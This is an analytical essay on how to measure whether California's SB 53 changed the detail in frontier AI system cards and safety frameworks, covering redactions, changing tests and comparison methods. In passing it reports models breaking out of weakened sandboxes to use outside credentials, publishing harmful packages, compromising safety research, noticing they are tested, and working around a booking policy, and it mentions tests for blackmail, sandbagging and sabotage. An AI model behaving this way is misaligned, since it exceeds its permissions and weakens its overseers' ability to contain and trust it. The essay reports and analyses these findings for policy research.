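The denominators differ because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. Two biology tests in the same card could differ by almost 20 points, so comparing a single test from one year with a single test from another could be misleading.

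If each criterion is scored by the card that best met it, developers fully met eight of the 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven. Reed and colleagues single out three that no card met: an example question, a full account of elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing time that testers used to get the model's best performance), and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk.

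The reasons offered for the three gaps are guesses. Example questions might reveal security-relevant information. Elicitation details might help attackers or be commercially valuable. Developers might find it hard to say in advance which results would change their minds, because they weigh many kinds of evidence together. Hazard is therefore a possible reason for leaving out example questions and elicitation details, though trade secrecy could also explain the missing elicitation details.

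OpenAI published its card in April and Anthropic published its card in May. On 27 June, Google published the version that Reed and colleagues graded. SB 53 didn't gain its publication duties until 8 July, so fear of those duties can't explain the seven gaps. If the same seven gaps appear in a 2026 card, the analyst shouldn't count them as losses caused by SB 53.

Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise for newer models and said their overall impression was that reports were growing more detailed over time. Nobody appears to have published a repeat by October 2026. Scoring the cards that the same companies published after January 2026 would be one of the easiest ways to add useful evidence on disclosure laws.

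### Sorting the missing facts

If a developer withholds detail because it could help an attacker, we should expect its card to omit what an attacker could use and keep what a reader needs to judge the test. If the developer is protecting trade secrets, the card should omit what a competitor could copy on any subject, including coding and mathematics. If the developer is being legally cautious, the card should omit statements that could prove false or reveal a broken promise.

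| | Hazard | Trade secrecy | Legal caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts most likely to be missing | Test questions, protocols, model answers, ways around safeguards | Training data, elicitation methods, computing budgets | Pass marks, exact results, claims about compliance |
| Topics affected | Biology, chemistry, hacking | Any | Catastrophic risk |
| Sample size and margin of error | Stated | Stated | May be missing |
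| Name of outside tester | Stated | Usually stated | Could go either way |

Specialists' practice supports the first column. SecureBio has as much reason as anyone to worry about biological hazards, yet for a model that was still unreleased, it published the number and names of its benchmarks, the question formats, and the share of questions that other models refused to answer. It kept the questions private. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) names SecureBio as Anthropic's partner in developing virology tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a paper about what companies should show outside testers, ranks details about methods as less sensitive than full transcripts, which might contain hazardous information.

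The test gives an upper limit on how many omissions can be explained by the risk of helping an attacker. Suppose a new card lacks ten facts that the previous one stated. Three are model answers or protocols, and seven are sample sizes, pass marks and margins of error. Only the first three could help an attacker, so that risk explains at most three of the omissions. It may explain fewer, because a company that wants to hide a bad result can remove the answers as well as the score.

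The remaining seven need another explanation, which may not be the law. A sample size may be missing through carelessness, since the people who write a card know the number and may forget that readers don't. Lack of time is a poor explanation for a missing sample size, because the number takes seconds to type once somebody has run the test. Careless gaps should be about as common before a law as after it, so a fact that a developer stopped stating is better evidence of the law's effect than a fact that never appeared.

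Missing detail about elicitation is the hardest to classify, because a good prompting method can help an attacker get more from the model and also help a competitor build a better one. The topic of the test can help distinguish the two reasons for withholding it. If a developer fully describes its prompting methods for coding tests but not for biology tests, hazard is the more likely reason. If it describes them for neither, trade secrecy is more likely.

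### Three real omissions

The Claude Opus 4 card describes a private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons but gives no example of one. This is close to what we would expect if Anthropic withheld detail to avoid helping an attacker, because it stated the number of questions but kept back their content. That risk doesn't fully explain the missing example, though. As Reed and colleagues point out, OpenAI had published an example question with the dangerous parts removed in an earlier study, and Anthropic could have done the same. The concern that questions might leak into training data is also a weaker reason for withholding one example than for withholding the whole set.

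The Gemini 2.5 Pro card compares the model's biology and chemistry scores with those of earlier Gemini models and leaves out the scores of human experts. Neither hazard nor trade secrecy can explain this, since other researchers had already published the experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (On the virology test the experts had faced a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

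Legal caution is a weak explanation for leaving out a comparison that makes a model look more dangerous, because SB 53 did not yet contain an accuracy duty that could apply to the card. Haste is also a weak explanation, because Google published the graded version three months after the launch. Google may have been in the habit of comparing its models with each other. The test counts against the first two explanations but does not show which of the others is right.

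The third omission comes from 2026, after SB 53 took effect. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Training data is contaminated when it includes test material, so the model's scores may overstate its ability.

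The risk of helping an attacker is a poor explanation for missing detail about benchmark contamination, because knowing that a mathematics benchmark leaked into the training data doesn't help anybody build a weapon. Trade secrecy fits better, because a careful account of contamination reveals something about where the data came from and how the company filters it. The company may also have lacked time, since somebody has to search a huge body of text for overlaps with the benchmark. Legal caution under SB 53 fits mainly if the contamination affected a test of catastrophic risk, where an unreliable score would undermine a statement that the risk is low.

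The public summary doesn't identify the lost details or report any explanation from Anthropic, so it isn't enough to determine the cause. The next step would be to compare the contamination passages in the new card and its predecessor and note which benchmarks they cover. If only the biology passages became shorter, that would support legal caution as the cause. If the coding and mathematics passages did too, trade secrecy or a change of routine would be more likely.

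Two other findings by Simula count against a general retreat for legal reasons. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did, although SB 53 covers all three. And the same card reports a test by the UK's AI security institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The analysts complain that Anthropic placed this result beneath a reassuring headline, but a company bent on removing damaging facts would hardly have kept it. (The accuracy duty may even have encouraged Anthropic to keep it.)

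### Redaction notes

A developer's account of why it removed something would be more direct evidence than the pattern of missing facts. SB 53 requires developers to describe the "character and justification" of each redaction. An analyst could collect these descriptions and check whether each stated reason fits the kind of fact removed. For example, public safety is a credible reason for removing a protocol but would be a suspicious one for removing a margin of error.

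No developer appears to have published a redaction note that cites SB 53. The law's redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). It doesn't apply to facts that the developer never put in its summary. Saying nothing is also safer than publishing a false note, because the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years and the Attorney General could later compare it with the note. The absence of notes is therefore not evidence that developers withhold little.

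The closest existing example is the series of Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic promises there to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim for a brief justification, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". Its list of reasons for redacting is broader than the one in SB 53 and includes confidential business information and contracts with third parties. Anthropic doesn't treat the list as complete.

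In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic lists one appendix in the table of contents as redacted, without a title. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one. METR tries to mark where unpublished evidence informed its conclusions, so readers can see which judgments they have to take on trust.

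Anthropic's August 2026 report redacts one incident, which Claude read and assessed, according to The Next Web. Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its assessment isn't an independent check. Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI describes as a very high bar, and the redactions are significant. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review but hadn't.

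The case for trusting Anthropic is that its reports contain so much unflattering material. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the exercise but came to welcome it because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. His approval still assumes that the company isn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

A developer can use one reason for withholding detail to hide another, because several reasons are often true at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which the developer promises to publish its evaluations while limiting information hazards and protecting "commercially sensitive information". A developer with that policy can remove a prompting method and truthfully cite either reason. If its real worry is a lawsuit, it can still cite public safety, which sounds most respectable,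 and readers who can't see the passage can't dispute it. The paper recommends that the developer set its redaction criteria in advance, which would leave less room to choose a reason afterwards.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a public log of restrictions, showing what categories of material a committee has withheld, who signed the decision, and when the committee will reconsider it. The reconsideration date would expose some false claims that material was withheld for public safety. If a developer cites public safety to withhold the description of a software flaw, that reason should no longer apply once everyone has installed the fix. A developer that still kept the passage secret would have to give another reason.

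## Growing capability and changing evaluation methods

A fact can disappear from a system card because the developer no longer runs the test that produced it. As models become more capable, old tests become too easy and new dangers appear, and evaluators replace simple quizzes with trials and expert judgement. The information available to report therefore changes with almost every model, even if the developer is just as willing to report it. An analyst who overlooks this may mistake a change in testing for legal caution.

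### What stronger models change

A test stops being useful for tracking danger once a model gets nearly everything right. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's newest model had essentially saturated ExploitBench, a hacking test. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic had listed ExploitBench among the tests on which Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5, so the test was still useful for comparing models then.

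AI safety documents also cover new subjects as models gain new abilities. For the November card, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model's actions. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Another section of the card covers whether the model publishes harmful material to public package registries, where programmers download code. Anthropic had disclosed in July that Mythos 5 did this during a badly configured test, so the section is probably a response to that incident.

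Developers can also publish extra documents when a model is more capable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 and added links to it in the model's system card. The changelog in that *System Card* (2026) refers to a commitment covering future frontier models "exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has chapters on the threat, the assessment method and the evidence. Anyone who scores only the system card will miss what is in these reports.

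A new model needs less safety testing if it is weaker than the developer's best one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its policy required new catastrophic-risk tests only for a "notably more capable" model or after six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic said Opus 4.1 met neither condition but voluntarily ran some automated tests. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, it argued that neither model advanced its capability frontier. System cards for such models can have less detailed risk sections for reasons unrelated to disclosure laws, so it is safer to compare a developer's strongest models with each other.

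### Anthropic's cards from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's cards grew more than sevenfold in sixteen months:

| Date | Model | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | just over 40 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 123 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 212 |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 244 |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 232 |
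| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 244 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 319 |

The first figure follows from Willison's remark in *System Card* that the May 2025 card was nearly three times as long as the one before. The second comes from the contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). The counts for the Opus models and Fable 5 come from commentary on the cards: dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) and Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

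The largest proportional jump in the length of Anthropic's system cards came in May 2025, before SB 53 contained any publication duties. About two thirds of the growth since the February 2025 card came from a detailed alignment assessment (30 pages of tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour) and a 22-page model welfare assessment, both of which Anthropic said it was including "for the first time". The 62 pages added between November 2025 and February 2026 may therefore not be an effect of the law, even though it took effect in between.

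By November 2025 the cards also had a long chapter of ordinary benchmarks, which the May card lacked. For example, the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions section 2.22, on page 34, which covers a test of how well a model uses websites. Such pages make a card longer without adding detail about safety.

The Future of Life Institute lists the pages that cover each risk in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has at least 148 pages. These lists can be used to estimate each topic's share of the card.

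| Topic | May 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 13 pages (11%) | 12 pages (8%) |
| AI research and autonomy | 12 pages (10%) | 12 pages (8%) |
| Hacking | 7 pages (6%) | 15 pages (10%) |
| Alignment | 30 pages (24%) | 65 pages (44%) |

The Institute may have drawn the section boundaries a little differently from Anthropic's contents list. Even so, biology's share fell by a quarter, although its page count hardly changed, because the alignment section more than doubled in length. In May, the hacking material was in the chapter on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but by September most of it came about 80 pages before the biology tests. Counting only the pages in the policy chapter would therefore have shown a decrease.

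### Tests that came and went

The May 2025 card lists ten biology tests. The Institute's list for September includes six of them, leaving out the weapons-planning trial, the bioweapons knowledge questions and the two rounds of expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand. That list is a summary, so Anthropic may not have dropped the missing tests. Sonnet was also Anthropic's smaller model line, which could explain a shorter programme.

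Over a longer period the changes are larger, especially for hacking:

| Area | Some tests in the May 2025 card | Some tests reported between June and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Weapons-planning trial, virology questions with images, evasion of DNA screening | The same virology test; team exercises with expert graders |
| AI research | Hard software problems, six machine-learning tasks, a staff survey | Estimates of how far AI speeds up research; outside testing |
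| Hacking | Puzzles in five categories, network challenges, Cybench | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, CVE Rediscovery |
| Alignment | Blackmail scenarios, sandbagging, subtle sabotage | Impossible tasks, scenarios based on real incidents, sandbox escapes |

In the June card, Anthropic still used the virology test, but by then as evidence about known weapons rather than novel ones. The newer hacking tests rely more on real software. CVE Rediscovery, for example, measures how many of 1,829 previously published software flaws a model can find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, so this test may not stay in use for long either.

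Anthropic has explained in general terms why old tests lose their value. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by dave.engineer, it wrote that the model's abilities "outpace some of the benchmarks we use". In one benchmark, the correct response was to refuse to change a basic economy flight, because the airline didn't allow it. Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight. Anthropic made a similar complaint about its quick biology tests in version 3.0 of its scaling policy. For Claude Opus 4.6, it also added "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of its safeguards (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't explain in any of these passages why a particular biology test disappeared.

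Some developers give specific reasons for dropping a test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, appeared in Anthropic's May 2025 card and in OpenAI's GPT-5 card. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. Google left two tests out of a research-engineering benchmark for Gemini 2.5 Pro because of security concerns about internet access. An analyst should record reasons like these beside each dropped test, since they are specific enough for outsiders to question.

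### OpenAI as a check

OpenAI's cards didn't grow in the same way. According to the Future of Life Institute's page ranges, OpenAI's GPT-5 card from August 2025 has 21 pages on biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 card has about 38. The gap is wider on alignment, at 6 pages to 65. In April 2026, thezvi still called OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops" in *GPT 5.5*.

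SB 53 covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, and thezvi considered GPT-5.5 competitive with Claude Opus for many purposes. So neither the law nor growing capability can have forced Anthropic to write so much more than OpenAI, and much of the difference must come from Anthropic's own choices.

OpenAI's list of tests also changed between the o3 card of April 2025 and the GPT-5 card four months later. The GPT-5 card repeated ProtocolQA and the long-form biology questions, and added TroubleshootingBench, which is based on mistakes people had made in real laboratories. The two repeated tests would allow a fair comparison of how fully OpenAI reported the same kind of test in each card.

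### Trials, judgement and long arguments

Better methods often produce results that are harder to report fully. In an invented example, a multiple-choice quiz has six facts worth stating, such as the number of questions and the pass mark. A trial with human participants has fifteen, because readers also need to know who took part, how the evaluators formed the groups, how long people had and who graded them. If one card states all six facts about the quiz, and the next card replaces the quiz with a trial and states nine facts, the share of these facts that is stated falls from 100% to 60%, even though readers get three more facts.

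The biology exercise in the November 2026 card shows the difficulty. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model often misjudged how novel its ideas were.

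These facts are useful, but Anthropic still had to weigh them against each other. It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. thezvi agreed, but complained that he didn't know what result would have met the threshold. Reed and colleagues had found the same gap in all three of the 2025 cards they graded. The move towards judgement may have made the gap harder to close, because a rule for weighing expert ratings against feasibility scores is harder to write than a pass mark for a quiz.

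Outside testing causes a similar problem, because a yes-or-no checklist gives a card a point for naming an outside tester, whatever the tester set out to establish. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It drafted the card's summary of the work, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. A good checklist would have separate entries for who the tester was, how much time they had, what question they examined and how much control they had over the text.

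Long arguments are harder still to score. Anthropic divides its case that misalignment risk is low into numbered claims, and in each new card it explains which ones have changed. thezvi reports that in the November card, Anthropic treated five of the eight main claims as intact and noted that stronger capabilities had weakened parts of the others. Most of the evidence is therefore in earlier documents. A scorer who reads only the new card will count that evidence as missing, while one who follows every link may give credit for evidence about an older model. Reporting scores with and without the linked documents lets readers see the effect of this choice.

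Even when a card states every fact on the list about a test, the score can be less informative than it used to be. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected they were being tested more often than its other recent models did, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict and can leave a test's main result in doubt.

### Splitting a change into reporting and composition

In an invented example, Card A describes 10 tests and reports 8 of them in full (80%). Card B, for the next model, describes 40 tests and reports 14 in full (35%). Eight tests appear in both cards, and the developer reports 6 of those in full each time. The 45-point fall therefore comes from the change in tests, not from less openness about the tests the cards share.

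| Group of tests | Number | In full in card A | In full in card B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both cards | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Retired after card A | 2 | 2 | |
| New in card B | 32 | | 8 |

The developer still reports 75% of the repeated tests in full. It retired two tests that it had reported in full and added 32, of which it reported only a quarter in full. The share of tests reported in full fell only because the mix of tests in the card changed. The number reported in full rose from 8 to 14.

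The same split works for any two cards that share some tests. Write s_A and s_B for the shares of the shared tests that cards A and B report in full. Let q be the share reported in full among the retired tests and n the share among the new ones. Finally, let a be the fraction of card A's tests that the developer retired, and b the fraction of card B's tests that are new. The total change is then

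(s_B − s_A) + b(n − s_B) − a(q − s_A)

The first term is the change in reporting, the second is the effect of adding tests, and the third is the effect of retiring them. In the example, they equal 0, 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −0.40, and −0.2 × (1.00 − 0.75) = −0.05, which add up to −0.45.

If Card B still reported 14 tests in full, but only 4 of them were shared tests and 10 were new, the reporting term would become −0.25, the new tests would contribute −0.15 and the retired tests −0.05. The total would again be −0.45, but more than half of it would come from the developer disclosing less about the same tests. An analyst would then examine whether legal caution, haste or one of the other causes explains that part.

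The split depends on matching tests correctly, and their names are unreliable. According to thezvi, the November card's Binary Exploitation Benchmark is the former OSS-Fuzz, so matching by name would wrongly count one test as retired and another as added. The May 2025 card's five categories of hacking puzzle reappear in September as the categories of 23 private challenges that Anthropic developed with the security company Irregular, which could be the same puzzles or replacements. Where a match is doubtful, I would calculate the split both ways.

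The reporting term is also less reliable when two cards share few tests. With eight shared tests, one test can move it by 12.5 percentage points. Cards published far apart may share very few tests, so it is better to compare each card with the next one and add up the reporting terms. Statisticians do something similar with price indexes when shops stop selling old products.

The law could also affect composition. A developer worried about the accuracy duty might replace a test that has a clear pass mark with a looser expert assessment, and the formula would count the lost detail under composition. The last published scores can help explain why a developer retired a test. Saturation is a good explanation if the model scored 99%, but not if its scores were approaching the level that would have required stronger safeguards.

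### The research threshold that lost its 2x

There are at least three possible reasons why Google DeepMind dropped the "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The new wording also replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates". Zhu's account suggests that the wording changed in the revision of 22 September 2025, a week before the governor signed SB 53, because DeepMind described that revision in a post and the next one in an itemised list.

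DeepMind may have dropped the figure because it was too hard to measure. To show that progress has doubled, a company needs a way to measure progress, a rate for 2020–2024, and an estimate of how fast progress would now be without AI. If this was the reason, we'd expect DeepMind to have also dropped hard-to-measure figures from other thresholds and kept the easy ones. Replacing the old figure with a new method of measurement would also support this explanation. But "historical rates" are no easier to measure than "2020–2024 rates", which counts a little against it.

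Anthropic's experience shows that measuring acceleration due to AI is difficult but possible. In September 2026 it still tested for a doubling, writing in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its measures did not show a sustained "2× acceleration" due to AI. In November thezvi cited an estimate of 1.88×, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28 and a result of 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits.

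DeepMind's models may also have been close to the threshold, and it may have wanted to avoid declaring it crossed. Internal estimates near 2x from the summer of 2025 would be strong evidence for this, as would a pattern of figures disappearing shortly before a model reached them. The public evidence suggests otherwise. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google reported that the model had reached neither of its levels for AI research, although it had crossed an early-warning threshold in hacking. More than a year later, Anthropic's models still seemed to be slightly below a doubling. DeepMind could have expected its models to reach 2x during the life of the framework, but they probably hadn't by September 2025.

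Finally, DeepMind might have removed the 2x figure to avoid a legal commitment, since the Attorney General could check it under SB 53. The timing fits both SB 53 and preparation for the European rules. But "e.g." marks the figure as an example, so it was a weak promise. Stronger evidence of a legal motive would be that DeepMind removed precise figures whether they were easy or hard to meet, or that it kept the 2x figure in an internal or confidential version of the framework. If its staff still used the figure, it can't have been too hard to measure.

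On this evidence, the weakest of the three explanations is that models were near the threshold, and I don't see a way to choose between the other two. Both could easily be true, since a lawyer is more likely to object to a figure that engineers can't measure reliably.

Anthropic's dispute with its critics shows the risk a developer takes by keeping a numerical threshold. Because the threshold was 2x, thezvi could argue that an estimate of 1.88 with a wide margin of error didn't show that Anthropic was below it. Anthropic's policy also counts acceleration that the company expects. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing, quoted by thezvi, that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected future models. This dispute would have been much harder to have if the policy had said only "substantially accelerating".

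### Why controlling for capability is hard

Capability and legal pressure have both risen over time for every leading developer, so it is difficult to control for capability by comparing cards for models with equal scores on a general index. Cards from 2024 describe weak models under little legal pressure, while cards from late 2026 describe strong models under several laws. Adding a time trend does not separate the two effects, because both capability and legal pressure increase with time.

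In an invented case, detail falls by 0.10 a year while a capability index rises by 10 points and legal pressure by one unit. If b is the effect of one index point and c the effect of one unit of pressure, the data tell us only that 10b + c = −0.10. All of these pairs fit perfectly:

| Effect of one index point | Effect of one unit of legal pressure |
|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.03 | +0.20 |
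| +0.01 | −0.20 |

The law may have increased detail, reduced it or had no effect. More cards that follow the same two trends don't help determine which, because each one gives the same equation.

Capability doesn't grow perfectly smoothly, and its irregularities can coincide with new laws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores in April 2026, three months after California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic first treated this as a one-time jump, but according to the November card, a lasting increase in the rate of improvement fits the scores better.

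Comparing model cards published close together can help separate the effect of capability from that of disclosure laws. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and the weaker Sonnet 5 three weeks later, under the same laws. As an invented example, if the stronger model's card scored 0.50 for detail and the weaker model's scored 0.56, and the models were 10 points apart on a capability index, each point of capability would reduce detail by 0.006. If Anthropic's best model had improved by 20 points over a longer period in which detail fell by 0.20, capability would account for 0.12 of the fall, and the law and everything else would account for the remaining 0.08.

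That calculation assumes that capability affects detail over the years the same way it does between two models in one month. It may not, because the weaker model's card can rely on comparisons with the stronger one, which changes what it needs to report. Capability also affects legal pressure. Under the accuracy duty, a developer has little to misstate about a model that can't help anyone build a weapon. Some of the apparent effect of capability could therefore come from the law, which has a stronger effect on documents about more dangerous models.

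The rules may also affect measured capability. The version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested before the November release was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and thezvi speculated that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to stay below 2x. The difference between versions is weak evidence for that, and models also change before release for ordinary reasons. But if a developer did weaken a model to avoid crossing a threshold, the rules would partly explain its measured capability, and controlling for capability would hide some of the rules' effect.

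## Comparing covered and uncovered developers, topics and models

Model capabilities, release pace and evaluation methods all changed in the same months as the law, so a longer series of the same documents can't separate their effects. Comparing those documents with ones the law doesn't cover can help. If new testing methods made everyone's system cards less detailed in 2026, cards from developers not covered by SB 53 should also have become less detailed. The size of that decline is a rough estimate of how much detail the new methods removed from covered developers' cards.

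Difference-in-differences is the arithmetic for this idea:

effect ≈ (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

In an invented example, the detail scores of covered developers' cards fall from 0.60 to 0.50, and those of uncovered developers' cards fall from 0.40 to 0.36. The estimated effect of the law is −0.10 − (−0.04) = −0.06.

To see what the subtraction assumes, suppose the law changes covered documents by τ and uncovered ones by σ. Without the law, the two groups would have changed by g_c and g_u. The covered group's actual change is then τ + g_c, the uncovered group's is σ + g_u, and the difference is

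τ − σ + (g_c − g_u)

This equals τ, the law's effect, if the law does not affect uncovered documents (σ = 0) and both groups would have changed by the same amount without it (g_c = g_u). The second condition is the parallel-trends assumption, and it can hold even if the groups start at different levels, as they do in the example. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because g_c is a counterfactual. The best available check is whether the groups changed alike before anyone expected the law.

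Whether the two groups would have changed alike without the law also depends on whether change is measured in points or as a proportion. The uncovered cards lost 0.04, which was a tenth of their detail. If the same cause would have reduced the covered cards' detail by a tenth too, they would have fallen to 0.54 without the law, and the law's effect is −0.04 rather than −0.06. An analyst can't tell from the data which version is right, and so should report both when the groups start far apart.

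No published study appears to have applied this method to AI safety documents by November 2026. In one of the nearest attempts, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than four million documentation cards on Hugging Face, along with discussions and edits, and found only about 1,500 records that mention the EU's AI Act. Most of the cards that mentioned it stated who was responsible for complying rather than how. The study has no comparison group. Other studies have compared signatories of the EU's Code of Practice with non-signatories, but only at a single date.

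### Developers inside and outside SB 53

The most obvious comparison is between developers above SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds and developers below them, but it is hard to tell which developers are in each group. Coverage depends on training compute, which Wan and colleagues found is among the things companies disclose least. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also treat which companies the law should reach as one of the choices California still faces in implementing it.

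The table gives a best guess for 2026. Its right-hand column follows the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Developer | SB 53's full duties | EU Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Signed |
| xAI | Almost certainly | Signed, but not the other two chapters |
| Meta | Almost certainly | Not signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Enough revenue; compute unknown | Signed |
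| Mistral (France) | Probably not | Signed |
| Alibaba (China) | Enough revenue; compute unknown | Not signed |
| DeepSeek (China) | Unclear | Not signed |
| Naver (South Korea) | Probably not | Not signed |

A Chinese developer with enough compute and revenue may be covered on paper, because the publication duties in Counsel Stack's text of the statute have no exception for foreign companies. But legal pressure depends on how likely a developer thinks a penalty is and how large it would be, so a Chinese developer that doubts California's Attorney General would sue it may feel almost no pressure.

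This comparison removes causes that affect the whole industry equally, such as a new fashion in benchmarks or a general improvement in how people write cards. It does not remove the many causes that affect leading developers more. Their models are the most dangerous, so they have the most hazardous detail to withhold. They also compete with each other for a lead of a few weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain serious incidents, and in November the European Commission asked both companies for more information about them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Leading American companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September (Euronews, 2026, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*). Any of these would make g_c differ from g_u.

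Other laws could invalidate the comparison. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the same four measures, including a safety framework, recur in American and international rules, so a developer outside SB 53 may have similar duties elsewhere. South Korea's AI law was due to take effect in January 2026, the same month as California's. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, some about safety and others, to more than 30 companies, about training data and copyright. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the recipients included Chinese companies, so after that date those companies weren't an unaffected comparison group either.

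Data collection can also differ between groups. According to Stanford CRFM, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon wrote their own reports for the 2025 Transparency Index, while the researchers wrote those for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, as well as for Anthropic and xAI. If the researchers missed Chinese-language documents one year and found them the next, the uncovered group would seem to improve.

Framework revisions allow a small comparison of covered and uncovered developers. From 2026 on, Naver weakened 11 of the 15 existing commitments that it materially changed (73%). The other five developers in Zhu's corpus that revised in the same period, all probably covered, weakened 106 of 147 (72%). The similar shares are weak evidence against the idea that SB 53 drove the weakening. But Naver is a single company with a single traced revision, so we can compare its share with that of the other developers,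 but not how the shares changed over time.

### Risk sections against the rest of the card

SB 53's requirements for risk summaries and accurate statements apply to catastrophic risk. System cards also cover other subjects, such as bias, privacy and ordinary coding benchmarks. An analyst can therefore compare a card's sections on biological weapons, hacking and loss of control with its other sections.

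Comparing the covered and uncovered parts of one safety document controls for many factors that are hard to measure, because the same company wrote both parts at the same time about the same model. If the developer was in a hurry, had just lost its best editor or had a new chief executive who preferred short documents, both parts should be less detailed.

Comparing covered and uncovered sections doesn't remove the effect of concerns about hazardous information, because the facts that could help an attacker are mostly in the sections the law covers. It may not remove the effect of changes in evaluation methods either. Replacing biology quizzes with trials and expert judgement made the biology section harder to report in full, and the bias section may not have gone through a similar change.

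The law could also affect the sections it doesn't cover, which would bias the comparison. A lawyer hired because of SB 53 probably reads the whole card. If the lawyer cuts exact figures everywhere, the uncovered sections lose detail because of the law, and the estimate is too small. The estimate is too large if staff move time from uncovered sections to covered ones. Suppose a team with no spare hours adds 4 points of detail to the risk sections to satisfy the law, and the section on bias loses 4 points as a result. The comparison gives +8, twice the law's effect on the risk sections.

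Much of an alignment section belongs with the covered topics, because tests for deception and sabotage bear on loss of control. Other parts, such as how often a model flatters its users, probably don't. Analysts who classify whole sections by their headings will misclassify some facts, so it is better to classify each fact separately before scoring any cards.

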